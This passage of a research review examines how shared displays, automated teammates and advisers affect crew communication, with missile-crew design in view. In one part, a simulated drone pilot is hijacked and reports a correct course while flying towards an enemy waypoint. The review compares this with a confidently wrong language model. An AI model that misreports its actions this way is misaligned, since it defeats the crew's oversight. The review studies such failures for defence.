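| Time viewing colleagues' vehicles (seconds) | 261 | 232 | 225 | 206 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 49.8 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 45.9 |

With both tools, teams sent 64 per cent fewer messages and finished contacts 17 per cent faster. Because every team tried every display, differences in ability between teams matter much less here than in Bolstad and Endsley's 1999 comparison. This is the best evidence from these experiments that a display can replace some of a team's talk while improving its work.

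Vehicles spent less time travelling when operators had the tools, which Gao and colleagues attribute to fewer wasted journeys and a better match between vehicles and contacts. The first experiment had pointed to the wait before somebody took a contact, but the tools did not significantly change that wait, so the gain did not clearly come from quicker assignments.

Both tools cut messages by more than half. White icons also reduced conflicts over contacts, but the list alone barely did. A drop in messages is therefore poor evidence that a display has taken over the messages' role in coordination.

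Operators' comments help explain the difference. An icon showed at a glance whether a contact was free, but its white colour hid what kind of contact it was. The list was better for spotting new or forgotten contacts, but it covered part of the map, and teams hid it about a fifth of the time. Teams that hid it longer also spent more time looking at colleagues' vehicles, so they still needed the information.

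A white icon comes close to the acknowledgement that common-ground theory requires, because it shows that somebody has acted on the contact. But it could not show that an operator had noticed a contact and decided not to act on it.

### When sharing leads to more talk

Gao, Cummings and Solovey found in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* that people who saw more of the same information talked more. They asked 24 pairs to search a simulated disaster area with 24 robots and mark each victim's position. In half of the pairs, each person controlled 12 robots and could not see their partner's video. In the other half, both people saw all the video feeds and could take over any robot their partner was not steering.

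Pairs who shared everything talked for an average of 178 seconds in a 25-minute session, compared with 53 seconds for pairs who divided the robots, and some pairs did not talk at all. The pairs who shared everything reported a lower workload, but they found no more victims and made no fewer errors.

Across all sessions, more talk was correlated with fewer errors (r = −0.309). The correlation appeared among pairs who shared the robots but not among those who divided them. Gao and colleagues suggest that partners who could see the same video were checking each other's marks and discussing mistakes. Pairs who shared the robots also deleted more marks than those who divided them (8.3 versus 6.0 per session), although the difference was not statistically significant.

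If this explanation is right, the shared video gave people more to talk about because it let them check each other's work, and the white icons gave them less because they showed what operators had been asking each other in typed messages. But in the robot experiment, pairs who shared a view also shared control, and deciding who would steer which robot may have produced much of the extra talk.

A shared display can also help when people cannot talk. Parush and Ma (2012), in *Team displays work, particularly with communication breakdown*, tested a team display in a simulated forest fire. Gao and colleagues report that it improved situation awareness and performance, especially when communication failed. This is a reason to give a shared display to a battery that may lose its voice link to battalion, even if the crew normally does well by voice. The display could be a valuable backup without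 being good enough to justify giving up the voice link.

### Which talk a display replaces

The clearest evidence that shared displays reduce speech concerns reports of status. In the 1999 air-defence game, Bolstad and Endsley counted six categories of speech: information from the commander, information from the officer and joint discussion, each split by whether it concerned an aircraft's identity. With the shared displays, only the commander's information on matters other than identity fell significantly. This included the sensor reliabilities, which the officer could now get from a screen. Spoken requests for identification, the officer's information and joint discussion did not change significantly. But with only 18 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest fall in any of them.

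Bolstad and Endsley remarked that team interaction declined with workload, but this decline did not extend to speech. Officers worked less from the commander's list, while commanders made more spoken requests for identification as more aircraft appeared. Other kinds of speech did not change significantly.

Gao and colleagues sorted chat messages by content and found the largest fall in a category they call information prompts. Most of these messages reported what an operator was doing or about to do. But the category also includes negotiation over conflicts, so its total does not separate the effect of shorter status reports from that of fewer disputes.

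Some negotiation probably disappeared because the white icons prevented disputes. But when two people claim the same contact, they still have to decide who gives way, even if the display shows both claims. In the first experiment, Charlie decided this by comparing distances. A designer could program the same rule, but it might send the nearest vehicle to a contact that its operator had good reason to leave alone.

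The display's effect on discussion of strategy is harder to judge. Chat about strategy was also most common without the tools, so the display may have removed some of the need for it. But every team had planned together for five minutes before the test sessions, so the operators knew what they had agreed when they saw a contact turn white. The experiment does not show how the tools would have worked for teams that had not planned together. In Bolstad and Endsley's 1998 study, pairs who planned together collected fewer penalties, which suggests that planning matters.

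People may also use a displayed fact differently from a spoken one. In the 1999 game, when sensor readings conflicted, officers without a shared display relied more on the most reliable sensor. Officers with either kind of shared display tended more to follow the majority of sensors, even though the abstracted display put the reliability figures on their own screens. Perhaps a percentage that a partner has just read out gets more attention than one in a corner of the screen. Bolstad and Endsley did not test that explanation, and they again counted many decisions by the same few officers as separate evidence.

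None of the experiments measured whether people voiced doubt about a label. The abstracted display let commanders see that the sensors had disagreed, but Bolstad and Endsley's categories did not separate challenges to an identification from other remarks about it. In Gao and colleagues' vehicle task, one operator identified a contact from an aerial view, and the others had little basis for objecting. The closest evidence is the corrections made by pairs of robot operators, but these concerned a partner's mistake, not a machine's. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that a display will lead a Patriot crew to question a false hostile label as a sceptical colleague might.

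### Students, strangers and short sessions

The participants were mostly young, and many were students. Bolstad and Endsley recruited their 1999 volunteers from a large university. In the robot experiment, 20 of the 24 pairs had never met before. The four pairs who knew each other tended to talk more, so pairs of strangers may not show how much a practised crew would talk. Practice may also matter in the vehicle task, where teams who had played more team video games finished contacts faster (r = −0.417).

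The sessions lasted between six and about 25 minutes, and participants usually had something to do. During a battery crew's long quiet watches, an occasional status report might also show that a colleague is still paying attention, so removing it could do harm that would not show up in a busy game. The participants also risked only points, which may have made it easier to shoot at everything, as pairs in the 1999 game began to do when nine aircraft were on the screen.

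Bolstad and Endsley cite an experiment by Banbury, Selcon and colleagues (1998) in which experienced military pilots showed one of the same weaknesses as volunteers on a similar identification task. The pilots treated a missing sensor reading as if it would have agreed with the main sensor. However, they held back from attacking when they could see that another sensor indicated a friendly aircraft.

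## Experiments on teams with an automated member or adviser

In the air-defence game and the vehicle task, people coordinated with other people. A Patriot crew also works with software that classifies tracks and recommends shots, and what helps two people work together may not help when one of them is replaced by a machine. Nancy Cooke's group has tested this with a synthetic teammate, a role on the team filled by a software agent or by a person pretending to be one. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied a machine that only gives advice, and tested whether two people catch its mistakes more often than one.

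### Three seats and one aircraft

Cooke's group uses a simulated ground station from which a crew of three flies a drone and photographs targets. The navigator plans the route and knows the restrictions at each waypoint, the pilot controls speed, heading and altitude, and the photographer operates the camera. Each crew member has screens only for their own role.

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) describes the three exchanges needed to photograph a target as information, negotiation and feedback. The navigator tells the pilot where the target is and how fast and high the aircraft may fly there. The pilot and the photographer agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera settings. The photographer then takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good enough to move on. If the navigator forgets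 to mention a minimum altitude, the pilot has to ask, and the aircraft may reach the target before the camera is ready.

The researchers calculate an anticipation ratio by dividing pushes (information offered unprompted) by pulls (requests for information). For example, a crew that volunteers 30 facts and asks 20 questions has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio rises when people volunteer more, but also when they ask fewer questions.

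This task is designed to require talk, since no single screen shows everything the crew needs for a photograph. It can therefore show which kinds of talk help and what happens to them when a machine joins, but not whether a crew with a good common display would still need to talk.

In her 2019 conference slides, *Human-Autonomy Teaming: Can Autonomy be a Good Team Player?*, Cooke first reports on all-human crews. Eleven crews flew ten 40-minute missions after each member had individually reached a set standard. Scores levelled off after about four missions. The crews' interaction also improved, but their knowledge changed little after the first mission. In another experiment, 39 crews returned after a break of several weeks, about half with new partners. Only crews that kept the same partners and took the shorter break (three to five weeks) avoided a drop in performance, although knowledge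 had not changed.

After the shorter break, well-informed strangers performed worse than practised crews, as interactive team cognition predicts. But the performance of crews that stayed together also declined after a break of 10 to 13 weeks, and a knowledge test may not detect that somebody has become slow at the controls.

### Software in the pilot's seat

The group then replaced the pilot with a program that flew the aircraft and exchanged typed messages with two people. Its developers built it in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thinking, with 2,459 if-then rules and nearly 58,000 stored pieces of knowledge. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reported on the project, which began in 2011. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of crew.

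Ten crews flew with the program, ten with a volunteer as pilot, and ten with an experienced experimenter who followed a script for passing on and requesting information. Crews with the experimenter scored highest. The other two groups' mission scores did not differ significantly. Cooke's slides describe this as equivalence, which is too strong a claim for groups of ten. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is large.

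At the targets, crews flying with the program took photographs less efficiently than crews with a volunteer pilot, and their efficiency fell as the missions went on. The program sent fewer status updates than human pilots did. The crews as a whole also sent fewer updates and repeated more requests, and their members asked for information more than they offered it. In one exchange, the program sent a request for the effective radius of a waypoint, and the navigator replied 32 seconds later that the waypoint had none. The navigator could have saved that time by supplying the information in advance.

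Cooke blames the program's failure to anticipate what the others needed. She also suggests that the people picked up its habits, an effect the researchers call entrainment. If so, a machine that never sends information unprompted could make two people worse at talking to each other, even about matters that don't involve it.

People may also treat a teammate differently just because they believe it is software. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, told some pairs that their third teammate was a person in another place and others that it was a synthetic agent, though it was always a person. In preliminary observations, teammates sent the supposed agent terse messages and tended to ignore it. A later experiment, *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, found that this belief did not significantly change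 how similar teammates' mental models were, but it did change how well people thought the team was thinking together.

It is also hard to tell why the experimenter's crews succeeded. The experimenter knew the pilot's job better and shared information at better times, and either could have raised the scores.

Mustafa Demir, a member of the group, studied the rhythm of the three exchanges by estimating a Lyapunov exponent for each crew. The exponent is positive if small changes in timing tend to grow and negative if they die out. Sample crews had values of −0.04 with the program, 0.02 with a volunteer and 0.05 with the experimenter, so the crew with the program had the most rigid rhythm. Cooke reports that crews performed best at a "sweet spot" of stability. This is plausible because a crew that always exchanges information in the same way may struggle when something changes, but the group's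 evidence for the pattern comes from the same data that suggested it.

*Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) compared all-human teams, teams of software agents and mixed teams on a simulated emergency-response task. The mixed teams scored higher and had better situation awareness than the all-human teams. How well members felt they were thinking together did not predict performance, so a crew's own impression of its teamwork is weak evidence of whether a machine has helped or harmed it.

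### When the screen or the pilot fails

Cooke's group next broke things on purpose. An experimenter played the software pilot so that it could fail in planned ways, an arrangement known as Wizard of Oz. The crews, numbering 21 or 22 (the slides give both figures), flew ten missions over two sessions and met three kinds of trouble:

- **Automation failures** were failures of equipment. If the photographer's flight data disappeared, for example, a colleague had to pass on the missing figures.
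- **Autonomy failures** were failures of the pilot, such as asking repeatedly for information that the crew had already supplied.
- **A malicious attack** sent the aircraft towards an enemy waypoint while the pilot's messages reported the correct course.

Crews overcame 65 per cent of the equipment failures, 64 per cent of the pilot's failures and 41 per cent of the attacks. With practice they got better at dealing with equipment failures but worse at dealing with the pilot's.

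The result for equipment failures shows that talking can often replace a lost display, though about a third of the time it did not do so well enough or soon enough. The drone crews in the later training experiment had between five and a half and seven minutes to solve each equipment failure, and a missile crew would have much less time.

The attack most closely resembles a false hostile label, because the machine gives people false information in the form they expect. The photographer's screen normally shows the waypoints and any deviation from course, so evidence contradicting the pilot's messages was available. But the 41 per cent figure is consistent with 9 of 22 crews, and each crew faced the attack only once, in the last ten minutes of the final mission. With so few crews, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 61 per cent. A crew could also notice the wrong course but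 fail to correct it in time.

Trust in the pilot fell over the missions, and the worst-performing crews trusted it least. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) also found that trust was related to performance in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. Crews that lost trust may have given up on the pilot too soon, or they may have lost trust because they kept failing. Cooke thought that equipment failures call for coordination, while handling the pilot's failures may depend more on people's attitudes and persistence.

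### Twenty seconds instead of sixty

Johnson and colleagues used that diagnosis to design two kinds of training. They recruited 60 people to form 30 crews, and an experimenter again posed as the software pilot. They gave ten crews one kind of training, ten the other, and ten a basic version.

In coordination training, the pilot set an example during one 40-minute practice mission by waiting only 20 seconds before sending or requesting information, instead of the 60 seconds in the basic script. Crews also learned what information their teammates could see. In trust-calibration training, the researchers warned crews that the pilot was still in development, that it made mistakes, and that they would have to be persistent with it. The pilot then answered late during practice, and a researcher prompted the crew to send the message again.

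All the crews then flew five missions, with two failures in each of the last four. Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and trust calibration to help with the pilot's failures.

| Compared with basic training | Coordination training | Trust-calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's failures overcome | More (p = 0.024) | No improvement |
| Equipment failures overcome | No improvement | No improvement |
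| Pushes divided by pulls | Higher (p = 0.030) | No clear difference (p = 0.517) |
| Efficiency at targets | Higher (p = 0.007) | No clear difference (p = 0.173) |
| Trust in the pilot after the last mission | No clear difference (p = 0.164) | Higher (p = 0.002) |

Neither prediction held. Coordination training helped with the pilot's failures instead, possibly because crews had learned to send information promptly and kept sending it when the pilot misunderstood. Johnson and colleagues suggest that it did not help with equipment failures because crews had practised one routine and had to invent another when a link broke or a screen went blank. For instance, a photographer who can't message the pilot has to send everything through the navigator. Nobody predicted the one improvement in handling failures, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

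Training had a large effect on talk, accounting for about a quarter of the variation between crews in the anticipation ratio, judging by the F value (F(2, 30) = 4.73). An earlier conference paper by Johnson and colleagues, apparently on the same experiment, reports that all three groups requested information equally often. The higher ratio therefore seems to come from people volunteering more information, not requesting less.

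The gain in efficiency was much smaller than it looks in print. Johnson and colleagues give a partial eta squared of 0.07, meaning that training explained 7 per cent of the variation left after allowing for the other factors. But their own figures, F(2, 934) = 3.20, give

(2 × 3.20) ÷ (2 × 3.20 + 934) ≈ 0.007

or less than 1 per cent, so the decimal point has probably slipped. As in Bolstad and Endsley's analysis of rounds, the degrees of freedom are also too high, because they treat each target as separate evidence although only 30 crews took part.

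Trust calibration kept the crews' trust in the pilot steady while it went on failing, as measured by responses to the single statement "I trusted the pilot". A longer questionnaire showed no significant effect. Steady trust in an unreliable pilot is not obviously well calibrated, and it made little practical difference because the crews had no other way to fly the aircraft. Trust in the software could matter more for a Patriot crew, which can hold fire if it doubts a label.

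Timing is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to a missile crew. The coordination training shortened a delay to 20 seconds, which is still longer than the 15 seconds a Patriot crew has in automatic mode. The training might help a crew share new information while a track is still far away, but there may be no time to do so once the system is ready to fire.

### A second person and the same wrong advice

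Skitka and her colleagues found no sign that a second person at the display made a machine's wrong advice less dangerous, although it should have if talking helps a crew deal with a failing machine.

The experiments began with people working alone. In *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students flew a simple simulator in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched several gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce 6 events out of 100 and gave wrong advice on 6 others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

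Skitka defines an omission error as missing an event because the aid did not announce it, and a commission error as following the aid's advice without checking it or even though other instruments contradict it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six. Even so, they did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for students without the aid.

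The crew experiment used 144 students, 48 working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the display and also worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on six. On average, crews made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Having a second person made no significant difference to either, a result Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in a journal article.

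Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31 per cent. If a second person missed events at the same rate but independently of the first, both would miss only about 10 per cent, or 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large. It could easily have failed to detect a reduction of half an error, so "equally likely" is too strong. But the result is strong evidence against treating two people at one display as independent checks, which is consistent with the earlier calculation of correlated errors.

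One possible reason is that the co-pilots were busy with sums and did not look up. People also tend to make less effort when others share responsibility, and Skitka cites an experiment in which three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as individuals at spotting brief flashes. A co-pilot may also have seen the problem and kept quiet, which the error counts do not measure. The communications specialist in a Patriot shelter also has other work to do, so the sums are not a good reason to dismiss the result.

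Telling people to check had little effect. Skitka gave one group the usual instructions, told another that it must verify the aid's advice, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every piece of advice. The prompt made no significant difference, and neither the prompt nor the instructions reduced omission errors. Commission errors averaged 3.84 for crews given the usual instructions, 3.31 for those told to verify and 2.59 for those taught about the errors.

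Skitka reports F(2, 72) = 12.80 for this effect of training, but if each group had 32 crews, the printed means and standard deviations give a value of about 3.8, which is still significant at the 5 per cent level. On those figures, teaching people about the errors was clearly better than the usual instructions but not clearly better than ordering them to verify.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals. Skitka's figures are consistent with this, since even her best-trained crews followed wrong advice more than 40 per cent of the time. She reports that the problem remained in a parallel NASA experiment with professional pilots, but that experiment tested only two-person crews, so it can't show what the second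 pilot contributed.

Making people answerable for their decisions is another possible remedy. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this in airline-style flight scenarios with pilots used to highly automated cockpits. Imposing accountability did not significantly change performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more inclined to say they feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing expected signs that had not been there. In a crew, others could mistake a confident false memory of this kind for independent confirmation.

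The pairs in Skitka's experiment shared a display and a general duty to monitor it. She did not test a co-pilot whose only job was to check the advice against the gauges, or one with a separate source of information. Either arrangement might work better and would not need a larger crew.

### Showing the machine's reasons

A designer could also try to make wrong advice easier to question by displaying the reasons for it. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls this agent transparency. In its model, which follows Endsley's three levels of awareness, the display shows what the machine is doing, then why, then the predicted outcome and its uncertainty.

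Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested these additions on 45 college students. The students watched a simulated ground vehicle accompany a squad of soldiers and answered questions about its activities. One group saw only the vehicle's current status. A second also saw the features of the surroundings that explained its behaviour, and a third saw those reasons plus projections and uncertainty.

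The extra information produced no significant difference in situation awareness or workload. Trust rose between the beginning and the end of the experiment only in the group that saw reasons without projections. Boyce and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such displays could improve soldiers' trust and awareness. Their results do not support the claim about awareness, though with an average of 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

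The rise in trust isn't clearly an improvement either. Boyce and colleagues cite the advice that appropriate trust matters more than high trust. Perhaps trust did not rise in the group with projections because those students had a more realistic view of the vehicle's limits, or perhaps the screen was harder to read. An experiment could distinguish these explanations only if the vehicle was sometimes wrong and the researchers counted how often people noticed.

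Other work from the laboratory has had more favourable results. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 study by Selkowitz and colleagues in which greater transparency supported situation awareness. In the 2022 paper's own experiment, 32 people guarded the area around a building while a simulated robot searched it. The screen showed the robot's goal, priority and expected loss, and its estimates of the participant's. When the robot spotted somebody, it asked whether its assessment was right, and the participant could reject the assessment and choose an explanation from a list.

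Some participants worked with a robot that communicated directively and others with one that was less directive. Their performance depended more on how busy they were than on the robot's style, although style had some effect on response time and workload. The answer to the robot's question provides the evidence of understanding that common-ground theory requires, but answering takes time, and a busy operator may press "yes" just to dismiss the question.

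Wright and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Fong and colleagues in which people guided a robot and both sides could ask questions. Most participants answered the robot's questions, but none asked it any because they thought they could judge its state from what it was doing. Some misunderstood how it worked. A classifier's ability to explain its output may therefore be of little use if the crew never asks for an explanation.

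It may help more to make the machine wait for a decision. According to *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), Ruff and colleagues found in 2002 that people operating several drones at once gained more when the software asked for consent before acting than they did under manual control or full autonomy. Patriot's semi-automatic mode also waits for consent. This gives a crew the chance to stop a mistake but does not make them likely to notice it. In Skitka's simulator, nothing happened until a person pressed a button, yet people still followed wrong advice more often than not.

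The Army experiments paired one person with one machine, so they cannot show whether displaying the machine's reasons would start a useful argument between two people. That seems to be the most valuable thing such a display could do. For example, an assistant who saw that only one sensor supported the classification "hostile" could raise that point with the officer.

### From scripted pilots to language models

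Most of this research used machines that were much simpler than current AI systems, or used no machine at all.

| Experiment | What played the machine | Main doubt about current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Routine drone missions in Cooke's slides | A program built from if-then rules | Better language software may not share its limits |
| Missions with failures in Cooke's slides | An experimenter | Real failures may look different |
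| Training by Johnson and colleagues | An experimenter with a script | A real agent may set a less consistent example |
| Crews studied by Skitka | An aid with planned errors | The number and kind of errors will differ |
| Transparency display by Boyce and colleagues | A simulated vehicle on a preset path | Explanations from a real system may be wrong |

The rule-based pilot's results are the least likely to carry over to language models. A language model, which produces text from patterns learned in large amounts of writing, can handle far more ways of phrasing a message, so people should need to repeat themselves less. But to volunteer the minimum altitude at the right moment, it must also predict what a teammate is about to do, and a model that writes fluently may not be able to do that.

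Fluency could make some failures harder to spot. Crews recovered less often when the pilot was hijacked but sent normal messages than when it kept asking for the same airspeed, an obvious failure. The comparison is rough because the attack came late in the final mission. Still, a language model that is confidently wrong is more like the hijacked pilot.

Skitka's findings are more likely to hold as software improves, because they concern where people look and whom they hold responsible. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of omission (r = 0.44) and commission (r = 0.66). A more capable adviser could strengthen that feeling.

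The drone experiments do not show whether people talk less to each other once an AI joins. Crews with the program sent fewer status updates, but that count includes the program's own updates, which were few. The navigator and the photographer may have talked to each other just as much. To find out, researchers would have to count only the messages between the two people, and compare crews whose third member is a person with crews whose third member is a language model. They would also need to record whom people ask. If the officer and the assistant each took their doubts to the same model instead of to each other, they could both get the same wrong answer and mistake it for agreement.

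*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 studies of people working with autonomous agents, most of them done in laboratories and with limited relevance to real work. In the experiments with a synthetic pilot, Cooke's crews communicated by typed text. When Cooke and Myers compared typing with speech in the same task, coordination differed, particularly because of the delay in chat. A crew that can speak across a shelter may volunteer more information and find it easier to interrupt.

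## Field trials and observation of working crews

Most crews in the experiments had spent only a few hours together, and an experimenter had usually decided in advance what would go wrong. People who work side by side for months pick up habits that nobody plans. The two classic accounts of these habits, from a Navy ship and a railway control room, predate current AI, but they describe in detail what people say around a shared display.

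### Lines on a chart

In November 1980, Edwin Hutchins was aboard a U.S. Navy ship to learn what sailors knew about its steam engines. He spent most of one day on the navigation bridge as the ship came in from the Pacific to Seattle. Hutchins (1995) traces *Cognition in the Wild*, his study of navigation, back to that day.

Near land, the navigation team worked out the ship's position by hand. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported the compass direction, or bearing, of each one by telephone. A recorder wrote the bearings down and a plotter drew them as lines on the chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position, and the team repeated the process a few minutes later.

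AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a chapter Hutchins published in 1990, explains why he thought team navigation was so robust. Sailors rotate through the different positions, so they know each other's jobs well. They can also see or hear much of what their colleagues are doing, which Hutchins calls their horizon of observation. They often help with tasks officially assigned to someone else. For example, a plotter who used to take bearings may realise that a strange figure means the lookout has picked the wrong tower.

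The chart also helps because it keeps the separate readings visible. Three bearings should meet at nearly the same point. If a lookout misreads the bearing of a landmark two nautical miles away by 10 degrees, that line will be about 650 metres out of place, and the three lines will form a large triangle. Anyone at the chart table can see that something is wrong and ask for the bearing again. A missile crew looking at a radar track labelled "hostile" has no such triangle to check, because the software has already combined the readings.

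In *Error as opportunity*, Hutchins and Colleen Seifert went on to study the team's mistakes. Navigation teams made surprisingly many, but they found and corrected nearly all of them. An observer who looked only at the finished positions would not have suspected how many errors there had been. Studies that score only a crew's final results could also miss corrected errors, and a low error rate does not show that the crew's talk was unnecessary.

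One objection to applying this to automated crews is that much of the talk on the bridge existed only because people had to carry numbers from one place to another, which satellite positioning now does with far fewer mistakes. The crew caught errors partly as a by-product of this talk, because others could question a bearing spoken aloud. Automating the exchange removes both the errors and the opportunity to catch them. Hutchins had no automated bridge to compare, so his observations can't show whether this is a net improvement, though for routine position-fixing it very probably is.

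The trade looks worse when equipment fails. Hutchins also describes a team that had to find a new way to divide the work after a major mechanical failure during a passage. The laboratory drone crews trained in only one routine got no better at dealing with broken links and blank screens. Sailors who have done each other's jobs have more experience to draw on when they need to improvise.

### What the assistant overheard

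Heath and Luff (1992), in *Collaboration and control*, studied the control rooms of the London Underground. A line controller ran the trains, and an information assistant sat nearby and kept passengers informed. Both could see camera pictures of the platforms and a large fixed display of the trains' positions.

The assistant often did not need to be told about a problem. When the controller asked a driver by telephone to wait at a station, the assistant could overhear and start preparing an announcement. Controllers also talked to themselves while reworking the timetable after a delay. Colleagues who needed the information could pick it up, and because the remarks were addressed to nobody, they did not interrupt anyone or require an answer.

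This sort of talk is hard to classify as explicit or implicit coordination, because the controller speaks aloud but neither asks nor tells the assistant anything. A researcher counting questions and reports might leave it out. It also demands less attention than most speech, because the listener can choose whether to attend to it.

Crew members sometimes tried to alert each other without speaking. AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, a summary of a paper by Heath and Luff, describes a controller who was responsible for running the trains but was on the telephone and missing a crisis on the train line. The assistant had noticed it and tried to attract the controller's attention by looking rapidly back and forth between the line display and a monitor.

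Crew members can tell at a glance what a colleague is attending to only if they can see where the colleague is looking. This is impossible when they work at separate sites, as a missile battery and its battalion do, and may be impossible when they use separate monitors in one vehicle. A single wall display therefore has an advantage over separate screens that show exactly the same information. Headsets make speech clearer in a noisy vehicle but have a similar drawback, because crew members listening to separate channels cannot overhear useful information.

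Heath and Luff suggest that new systems may fail because their designers pay too little attention to ordinary working practice. Their control room observations make this plausible, but they chose revealing episodes and had no comparison group. They could show how an overheard remark helped, but not how often one distracted somebody. The line display also showed only where the trains were, without classifying anything, and the staff decided what that meant.

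### A robot with a crew of five

*US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer, et al., 2019) reports on one week of U.S. Army trials of partly automated vehicles at Fort Benning, Georgia, in October 2018. Each five-person crew sat in one military truck and controlled a second, uncrewed truck that carried a remotely operated gun. One crew had four soldiers and the other had four Marines, and an engineer drove for each.

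The commander, the gunner and the robot's operator each had a screen with a map, video and alerts drawn from the same data. The fourth crew member, who ran a long-range sensor and marked targets with a laser, had no such screen and had to keep climbing back into the vehicle for directions or clarification. Crews asked for a screen for the sensor operator to avoid these trips and the extra talk. Few other observations of working crews show what happens to a member who lacks the shared display.

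Crew members still valued the rest. They said that most firefights are over in ten seconds and that communication was the key to speeding things up, and they asked for more training in it. None reported information overload, and they wanted more information on their screens.

Some of the problems that week show what a shared display leaves out. In one run, the commander had the robot driven to a spot where the gunner could not turn the weapon far enough left, so the crew had to repeat the engagement. At another point, the symbol for the crew's own vehicle stopped moving on the map. The crew could easily notice this because they were sitting in the vehicle, but if the symbol had been for another vehicle several kilometres away, they would have needed someone to tell them.

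#### Who spoke to whom

Anthony Baker, one of Schaefer's co-authors, transcribed recordings of the two crews and counted who spoke to whom. AFCEA's *Assessing Communications of Humans and Autonomous Systems*, an article from a military electronics association, gives his main findings. In the soldiers' crew, exchanges between the commander and gunner made up almost half of everything said, and the commander and sensor operator never spoke to each other. In the Marines' crew, exchanges between the commander and gunner made up about 35 per cent, and the rest was spread more evenly.

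Four people form six pairs, so each pair would have about 17 per cent of the talk if the crew divided it equally. The Marines' talk was therefore also concentrated between the commander and gunner, but to a lesser degree.

The soldiers scored higher every time the two crews did the same kind of run. The maximum was 700 points.

| Run in October 2018 | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| 22nd, no ammunition | 519 | 477 |
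| 23rd, live fire | 306 | 178 |
| 24th, blanks | 655 | 543 |
| 24th, no ammunition | 672 | 516 |
| 24th, no ammunition again | 683 | 601 |
| 25th, no ammunition | 677 | 579 |
| 25th, live fire | 563 | 327 |

The seven runs were all by the same two crews, so they show that one crew did better than the other but not why. They don't establish that a crew with an armed robot should keep its talk narrow. All four soldiers had already qualified on the type of gunnery test used, while the Marines were experienced machine-gunners who knew it less well. Baker himself thinks the Marines talked more widely because they were still working out the task. If so, their wider talk was a result of their difficulties, and they might have done worse without it.

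According to Schaefer and colleagues, evaluators scored performance, timing and team communication, and deducted points when crew members responded incorrectly to commands. A crew would therefore earn points just for keeping to the standard exchange between commander and gunner. Researchers would have to separate hits and times from the communication scores to find out whether that exchange helps a crew hit targets.

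Faulty equipment also affected the scores, especially with live ammunition. On the 23rd, neither crew fired in three of the seven engagements. On the 25th, the soldiers' gun jumped on the screen as the gunner was pulling the trigger. It later fired too high, which led to a ceasefire. The Marines' gun kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch.

Fischer and colleagues found in 2007 that talk was spread more evenly in successful search-and-rescue teams than in unsuccessful ones, where a few people dominated. There may be no best pattern for crews in general, because a search party needs to hear whatever anyone has seen, while a gunner needs one clear order. A missile crew deciding whether a label is wrong is doing something closer to searching, and may then need to switch within seconds to the clear, single orders needed for firing.

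### Four crews at Fort Carson

In a 2020 Army trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers riding in modified armoured vehicles controlled armed robotic vehicles, with one person operating each robot and another firing its gun. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports the live-fire scores of four crews. Each crew faced seven engagements and needed at least 70 out of 100 points to qualify on each one.

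| Crew | Total out of 700 | Engagements qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 689 | 7 |
| 6 | 685 | 7 |
| 4 | 600 | 6 |
| 7 | 299 | 3 |

Brewer and colleagues give crew 3's total as 684, but its seven scores add up to 689, which fits their overall average of 568.3. Crews qualified on 23 of the 28 engagements and failed the other five by a wide margin, scoring zero on four and 5 on one. Crew 7, the least experienced, had four of these five failures, which Brewer and colleagues attribute to its slowness in identifying, engaging and destroying targets.

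The soldiers had limited trust in the machines despite the good scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, the robots' operators rated their trust in the cameras and other awareness systems at 25.9 on average, compared with 50.6 for the robots' gunners. In the controlling vehicles, operators averaged 52.3 and gunners 42.9. Ratings varied widely within every group, with standard deviations of more than 30 points.

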